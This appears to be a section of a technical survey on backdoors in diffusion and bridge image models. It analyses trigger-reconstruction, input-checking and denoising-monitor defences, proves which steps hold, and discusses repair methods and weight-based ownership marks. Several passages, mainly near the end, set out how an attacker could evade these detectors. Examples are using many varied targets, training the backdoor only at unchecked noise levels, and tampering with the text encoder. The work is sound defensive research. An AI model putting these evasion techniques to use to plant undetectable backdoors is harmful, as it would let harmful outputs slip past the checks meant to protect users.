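Nobody seems to have found such a pair of queries for images. Adding two blurred faces gives a double exposure, not a blurred face, so the average clean risk doesn't measure how the model will handle it. Restoration is also not linear, because the model has to fill in details that the blur removed and may fill in different ones each time. Subtracting two of its outputs therefore doesn't give a third valid picture.

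Images have weaker symmetries. For example, a user can mirror a blurred photograph, have the model restore it and mirror the result back. But a patch on the photograph survives mirroring, and the attacker can train the backdoor to respond to both versions. In general, if a random transformation brings the triggered image within total variation distance $\eta$ of the clean inputs, the risk of the model's answer is at most $p+\eta$. If the mirrored patch never occurs in clean images, $\eta=1$ and the bound is vacuous.

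Replacing suspicious starting noise with fresh noise works because diffusion models that start from pure noise have an exact symmetry. A prompt contains information that must be preserved, so a random paraphrase might remove a trigger word but would leave a trigger that lies in the meaning.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether mitigation is possible for broader classes of functions that are common in real data. They also ask whether access to a model's weights could provide new forms of self-reducibility, since all their methods use only the model's answers.

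## What the tested defences do, and which steps are proved

The published attacks on diffusion models use no cryptography. Their trigger is a shift in the starting noise or an unusual word or phrase, and most of them make the model produce the same image, or the same kind of image, every time. Practical defences search for such regularities and often find the backdoors that their developers planted as a test. But a defence offers a guarantee only if every successful attack must show the regularity that the defence searches for.

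### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has the weights can search for the trigger. Elijah (2023) and TERD (2024) do this for models that start from pure noise. *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) develops a later version and tests it on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models.

The search adds a random image $r$ to each noise sample in a batch, generates pictures from the results, and adjusts $r$ until the pictures resemble one another. It measures resemblance with CLIP, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. If at least half of the pictures form a single group of similar pictures, the method reports a backdoor.

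Clean models also have what Jiang and colleagues call natural triggers, which make them generate near-identical images, usually random noise or a single colour. Low diversity is therefore not enough to identify a backdoor. The search also penalises images whose entropy (how varied the pixel values are) is outside the range of ordinary pictures. Without this penalty, detection accuracy fell from 100% to 65% for BadDiffusion, from 100% to 75% for TrojDiff, and from 97% to 51% for VillanDiffusion, which extends BadDiffusion to more samplers and model types. Using the penalty means assuming that the attacker wants a recognisable picture, which is reasonable for most harmful images.

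With the penalty, accuracy was 97% for one group of VillanDiffusion models and 100% for every other group. In the same tests, Elijah's accuracy was only 62% and 50% on two of the VillanDiffusion groups. The triggers Elijah reconstructed activated VillanDiffusion backdoors at most 12% of the time, compared with 83% to 100% for those from Diff-Cleanse.

Even if the method had raised no false alarms on the 177 clean models, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-alarm rate is below about 1.7%. The detection rate applies only to the three attacks tested. The score above which two pictures counted as similar also depended on the attack. Jiang and colleagues state that it was 0.9 in all experiments, but their appendix gives 0.75 for attacks whose target is a class of images. A defender does not know in advance which kind of target to expect.

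### The shift that every noise trigger needs

For triggers in the starting noise, we can prove that a successful attack leaves a trace. Rearranging the bound for random starting noise shows that raising the risk from $p$ to $q$ requires a trigger of length

$$|r|\ \ge\ \Phi^{-1}(q)-\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

If the clean risk is 0.000003 and the attack succeeds 90% of the time, the trigger must have length at least 5.8. This bound holds for every network and every harmful set $U$, provided the trigger only shifts the noise and the attacker chooses it without seeing the noise.

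A defender who knows $r$ can detect such a shift. It moves the noise by 5.8 standard deviations in the direction of $r$, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate catches 99.97% of triggered starts.

A defender who doesn't know $r$ could measure the length of the noise instead. For a CIFAR-10 image, the squared length averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of 78, and the trigger adds only 34. At the same false-alarm rate, this test detects about 3% of triggered starts. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024) similarly object in *UFID* that an imperceptible trigger can evade DisDet, which checks whether the starting noise looks Gaussian.

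This explains why defenders try to reconstruct the trigger. TERD uses its reconstruction to check individual inputs. In tests by Guan and colleagues, it detected every triggered start from BadDiffusion and three versions of TrojDiff with no false alarms, with results rounded to two decimal places. Those triggers were probably much longer than 5.8, since one was a picture of Hello Kitty.

The proof does not cover the reconstruction of the trigger. The triggers that Diff-Cleanse found looked different from the real ones even when they worked, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that a backdoor creates a space of working triggers. A substitute trigger is enough to show that the model has a backdoor, but if it is almost perpendicular to the real one, measuring the noise in the substitute's direction will not reveal which inputs carry the real trigger.

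### UFID and its theorem

UFID checks individual inputs without access to the weights. It makes four copies of the starting noise, adds fresh noise with a weight of 0.01 to each, and generates images from the original and the copies. It rejects the input if the images are more similar than a threshold set using 20 clean inputs. For text-to-image models, it appends random phrases such as "Iron Man" to the prompt, since a backdoored model may still produce its target despite them.

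Guan and colleagues measure performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. UFID's AUC was 0.96 to 1.00 on models that start from noise and 0.81 to 0.96 on text-to-image models.

A lemma, a theorem and a corollary support the method. According to the lemma, if a clean model's outputs are Gaussian with variance $v_c$ when it starts from standard noise, then raising the variance of the starting noise to $\rho^2$ lowers the variance of the outputs to $v_c/\rho^2$. The proof assumes that the network estimates the larger noise correctly, although its training never included noise of that size.

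A perfect model of Gaussian data is a counterexample to the lemma. In the limit of complete noising, its deterministic sampler maps a starting point $z$ to $\mu+\sqrt{v_c}\,z$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the data. Doubling the variance of the starting points doubles the variance of the outputs, whereas under the lemma it would halve. With the random sampler, the output hardly depends on the starting point, so the variance of the outputs stays the same.

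The theorem introduces the variance of triggered outputs, $v_b$, and assumes that

$$v_c\ge v_b+\rho^2 .$$

Dividing the theorem's assumption by $\rho^2$ gives its conclusion that the two variances still differ by at least 1 after the noise is added, so the theorem assumes the difference in diversity it is supposed to establish. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, the assumption cannot hold, because no pixel has a variance above 1 and the proof sets $\rho^2=2$. The algorithm's weight of 0.01 raises the variance of the starting noise only to 1.0001.

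In the corollary, a difference in variance implies a difference in distance, and this step needs neither the lemma nor the theorem. For example, if clean outputs have a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel and triggered ones 0.1, two independent clean images of CIFAR-10 size are on average at least 31 units further apart than two independent triggered ones.

The images that UFID compares are not independent, because they come from almost the same starting noise. With a deterministic sampler, starting noises that differ by about 1% could produce nearly identical clean images, which UFID would reject. UFID's good results on BadDiffusion and TrojDiff probably depend on the fresh noise that the sampler adds in later steps.

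UFID has no way to separate triggered outputs from clean ones when the assumption about diversity fails. This happens with the BadT2I attack. When an invisible character appears in the prompt, the model draws a bike wherever the user asked for a motorbike, and the bikes are as varied as ordinary images. Guan and colleagues found that UFID could hardly distinguish these outputs from clean ones. When they added a CLIP score, which measures how well the image matches the prompt, the AUC rose to between 0.86 and 0.94 for three kinds of BadT2I attack. This version relies instead on the triggered image contradicting the prompt.

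### Monitoring the denoising steps

A third group of defences examines what happens during generation. NaviT2I masks parts of the prompt and measures how much the network's internal activations change in the first denoising step, on the assumption that a trigger changes them more than ordinary words do. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, look at later steps as well. Their detector, TNC-Detect, needs only a log of the network's noise estimates $\hat\epsilon_t$, which a company could give to an auditor without revealing the weights. It computes the mean squared difference between successive estimates,

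$$\mathrm{TNC}_t=\frac1d\,\|\hat\epsilon_t-\hat\epsilon_{t-1}\|^2 ,$$

where $d$ is the number of values in an estimate. From 500 clean prompts, the auditor calculates the mean and standard deviation of this quantity at each step. The detector flags a prompt if any checked step exceeds the mean by more than a certain number of standard deviations. That number is 2.5 at the step where clean prompts vary most and rises to 6 where they vary least. A constant 2.5 would cause many false alarms. If the values were normal and independent, it would flag about 18% of clean prompts over the 31 checked steps.

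Wang and colleagues compared the detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model. Half of the 1,000 test prompts for each attack contained a trigger, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

| Attack | Effect of the trigger | UFID | NaviT2I | TNC-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | Adds a patch to the image | 50.9% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| BadT2I, sentence | Adds a patch to the image | 58.9% | 74.5% | 91.2% |
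| EvilEdit | Turns a dog into a zebra | 54.2% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | Replaces the whole image | 91.9% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Personalisation | Turns a dog into a toy dog | 66.7% | 52.7% | 74.9% |
| Average | | 64.5% | 75.1% | 86.1% |

The 11% improvement that Wang and colleagues report is the gap in percentage points between the last two averages. UFID works well only when the trigger replaces the whole image, because otherwise the rest of the picture still varies. NaviT2I works less well against the personalisation attack, whose effects appear mostly after the first step. Even TNC-Detect misclassifies about a quarter of the prompts for two of the attacks.

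TNC-Detect is also fast. It needs about eight denoising steps per prompt on average, while UFID needs 200. On the larger model SDXL, its average accuracy over four attacks fell to 78.5%. Stable Diffusion 3 does not estimate noise in the same way, so Wang and colleagues compared successive intermediate images instead. This gave an average accuracy of 81.1% on the two BadT2I attacks, while NaviT2I was barely better than guessing.

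### Successful attacks without a trace

We can prove that some known attacks leave a trace. A network that has learned BadDiffusion exactly adds nearly half of the trigger $r$ to its noise estimate at the noisiest times. Averaging its estimates over many starting points that contain the trigger would therefore reveal a multiple of $r$. But this result depends on BadDiffusion's noising process, and another attack can use a different one.

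Wang and colleagues give no theorem for the jumps in the noise estimates, only measurements, and a successful attack does not need to cause them. Consider a text-to-image model that has learned perfectly to produce one fixed image $x^*$ in response to a trigger. Its noise estimate is

$$\hat\epsilon_t=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^*}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

The deterministic sampler moves from $x_t$ to

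$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,x^*+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat\epsilon_t .$$

Inserting this into the formula for the next estimate gives $\hat\epsilon_{t-1}=\hat\epsilon_t$. The estimates never change, so $\mathrm{TNC}_t$ is 0 at every step, and a detector that flags only unusually high values misses the backdoor.

Real networks learn their targets imperfectly, which may explain some of the measured jumps. Another possible cause is classifier-free guidance, which the calculation above leaves out. This common technique exaggerates the difference between the estimates with and without the prompt.

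A second threshold for unusually low values would catch this perfect backdoor, but some attacks defeat every rule based on noise estimates. Rickrolling, one of the attacks in the UFID experiments, tampers with the text encoder, the network that converts a prompt into numbers for the image generator. If the prompt contains a Cyrillic "o", the encoder produces the numbers for a sentence the attacker chose, such as "a drawing of a bird with blue eyes". If those numbers match exactly, the image generator receives the same input as when an honest user types that sentence, so the noise estimates have the same distribution in both cases.

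A detector that uses only these estimates therefore flags the triggered prompt exactly as often as the honest one. If the attack is imperfect, the two rates differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. To do better, the defender has to compare the image with the words the user typed, as the extended version of UFID does, or check the finished image for harmful content.

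### Repairing the model

After finding a backdoor, Diff-Cleanse tries to remove it by pruning, which means deleting parts of the network. It estimates each weight's importance, which is how much the loss would change if the weight were 0, by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it. For example, a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 0.5 has an importance of 0.1. Diff-Cleanse then adds up the importance of the weights in each channel, a group of weights that work together, and deletes the channels whose importance for the reconstructed trigger is highest relative to their importance for clean images.

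Deleting 1% to 2% of the channels was enough to remove the backdoors, while a method that deleted the channels least important for clean images had to delete 5% to 13%. Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on images that the compromised model had generated from clean noise. FID rose by about 3 to 4 points. On CIFAR-10, finding the trigger took 2 to 8 minutes, pruning about 1 minute and fine-tuning about 40 minutes, compared with at least 18 hours to train a model from scratch.

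In these experiments, Jiang and colleagues used the smallest amount of pruning that eliminated the backdoor. They measured the remaining attack success with the real trigger, but a defender would have only the reconstructed one. The type of pruning also matters. When Jiang and colleagues set individual trigger-sensitive channels to zero without changing the network's structure, the backdoor changed form, and the target image appeared without a trigger.

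TNC-Detox, the repair method of Wang and colleagues, starts from a single flagged prompt. A language model writes 100 longer prompts that contain the original word for word, so they keep the trigger even though nobody has identified it. A clean image model then generates a reference image for each prompt. The defender fine-tunes the compromised model to denoise these reference images under the triggered prompts. Another term in the loss pushes the model's noise estimates for the reference images away from those for its harmful images. The training covers only the noise levels where the detector found anomalies, and it takes about three minutes.

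Across four attacks, the average success rate fell from 84.9% to 1.5%. Wang and colleagues report that the method invalidates 98.5% of triggered samples, but the attacks had already failed on 15.1% of those samples before the repair. The average FID on clean prompts hardly changed, because a large improvement for one attack offset increases of 4 to 8 points for the other three.

Neither repair method comes with a bound on the remaining risk. TNC-Detox also addresses only the trigger in the flagged prompt, so it is not designed to remove a second backdoor that nobody has activated yet.

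### Attackers who know the defence

All three papers test the defence against an attacker who knows how it works. Jiang and colleagues trained backdoored models with a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and triggered noise. Diff-Cleanse still found and removed the backdoor at the two moderate penalties, and the strongest penalty ruined the training. But the penalty is meant to hide the channels that the pruning step targets. It doesn't make the triggered images more varied, and the detection step relies on their low diversity.

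Guan and colleagues tested a more direct countermeasure against UFID, in which the attacker mixes clean images into the set of targets. Detection became less accurate as the share of clean images rose, but the generated images also moved away from the attacker's target, a picture of Mickey Mouse. Guan and colleagues count this as a failed attack, which is right if the attacker needs one particular picture. But an attacker who is satisfied with any of 1,000 different pornographic images could use all of them as targets, and the attack would still succeed while producing more diverse images.

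Wang and colleagues describe three ways to evade TNC-Detect. In the first, the attacker penalises changes between successive noise estimates during training. This makes detection worse, but it also clearly reduces image quality, with and without the trigger. In the second, a user changes the strength of classifier-free guidance. The attack still succeeds every time, and detection gets much worse unless the auditor has a separate set of clean measurements for the new strength.

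In the third, the attacker trained the backdoor only at low noise levels, which the detector does not check. The two BadT2I attacks failed completely. When the attacker trained only at high noise levels, both attacks succeeded every time, and the detector was about 94% accurate. Wang and colleagues explain that the late, low-noise steps settle only fine details, so they cannot change what the image shows. This is good evidence for the patches tested, but a harmful set $U$ may include images that are harmful because of a fine detail, such as a number hidden in an ordinary-looking picture.

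### Bridge models have no noise to test

No published work seems to have tried these defences on bridge models, and no defence designed for bridges seems to have appeared since MixBridge. The proof that a trigger needs a minimum length assumes a random start, which a bridge does not have. The defender also cannot test whether an input follows the right distribution, because nobody knows the exact distribution of users' photographs.

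UFID's rule would also have to change, because a bridge model that is working correctly should return nearly the same face each time it sharpens the same blurred one. According to Wang and colleagues, DADet, a 2025 defence for diffusion models that take an image as input, also looks for a loss of diversity. It may face the same problem in restoration tasks.

A defender could instead compare outputs for different inputs. A backdoor with a single target turns 100 different blurred faces into the same picture, whereas a clean bridge turns them into 100 different sharp faces. A defender with access to the weights could search for a patch that makes the outputs the same, much as Diff-Cleanse searches for a shift in the noise. The attacks in MixBridge would make this harder, because they use ten malicious images for each backdoor. If the ten were equally common and unlike one another, the largest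 group of similar outputs would contain 10% of the total, below the 50% at which Diff-Cleanse reports a backdoor.

TNC-Detect is easier to adapt, because a bridge network also makes an estimate at every step and the defender can record these estimates for clean inputs. But a bridge that has learned a fixed target perfectly would estimate the same final image at every step, so the backdoored estimates would again be unusually smooth.

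### Ownership marks and small changes to the weights

Developers sometimes plant a backdoor in their own model as an ownership mark, so they can later prove that somebody copied it. A thief who wants to erase this mark has the same problem as a defender who wants to remove a malicious backdoor. *Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how easily changes to the weights destroy these marks. For a mark called SleeperMark, random changes had to reach a size of 0.009 before verification became noticeably worse, while changes in the most damaging direction only had to reach 0.0003.

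This suggests that very small changes to the weights can remove some backdoors, but the defender has to know which direction to move them in. Finding that direction for SleeperMark requires the owner's secret test for the mark, just as a defender would need the trigger. TNC-Detox gets its direction from the flagged prompt and the clean reference images. It trains for 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.000005, so with its optimiser each weight moves by roughly 0.00025 at most, close to the 0.0003 that damaged SleeperMark.

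Cert-LAS is a trigger-free mark with a certificate against a thief's changes to the model's weights. Qi and colleagues train the generator so that a secret classifier consistently assigns its images to a chosen wrong class, while the images look normal to people. To check a suspicious model, a trusted authority repeatedly adds random noise to its weights and measures how often the classifier assigns its images to that class. If this happens significantly more often than with an unmarked model, the authority concludes that the model is a copy. Qi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the difference between the two rates, which holds as long as the thief's changes stay within a certified range.

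Randomized smoothing of weights works like randomized smoothing of images. Suppose the noise in layer $l$ has standard deviation $\sigma_l$, and the noisy model shows some behaviour with probability $p$. If somebody then changes the weights of each layer by a vector $v_l$, the Neyman–Pearson argument gives

$$\text{new probability}\ \ge\ \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-D\right),\qquad D^2=\sum_l\frac{|v_l|^2}{\sigma_l^2} .$$

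For $p=0.99$ and $D=1$, the behaviour still occurs at least 91% of the time.

Qi and colleagues put more noise on layers that change more during fine-tuning, while keeping the average variance the same. With two layers of equal size, noise levels of 0.13 and 0.056 have about the same average variance as 0.1 in both. If nothing else changes, a change of length 0.1 adds 0.77 to $D$ in the first layer and 1.8 in the second. The paper incorrectly describes the two noise patterns as equivalent for all weight changes. The uneven pattern helps only if the thief changes mainly the layers with more noise.

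The same argument would apply to a malicious backdoor. If the output on a triggered input is in $U$ with probability 0.99 under weight noise, then no repair with $D\le1$ can reduce the noisy model's triggered risk below 91%. The attacker would then have a certificate, but it covers only the model with noisy weights, and a defender can run the repaired model without noise.

It also covers only very small changes. In a network with 100 million weights and the same noise level $\sigma$ everywhere, moving each weight by $\sigma/10{,}000$ gives $D=1$. For a repair that moves every weight by 0.00025, $D$ stays below 1 only if $\sigma$ is at least 2.5, which is far larger than typical weights and would destroy the model. Ordinary fine-tuning in the right direction could therefore still remove a backdoor certified in this way.

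Used in the other direction, the argument protects the defender. If a malicious trainer changed a clean model by at most $D$, and the clean model with noisy weights has a risk of $\rho_0$ on the triggered input, then

$$\text{triggered risk}\le\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\rho_0)+D\right)$$

for the altered model with noisy weights. The trigger can have any size, and the bound holds for bridge models as well as diffusion models. But to measure $D$, the defender would need the clean weights, and could then simply use the clean model.
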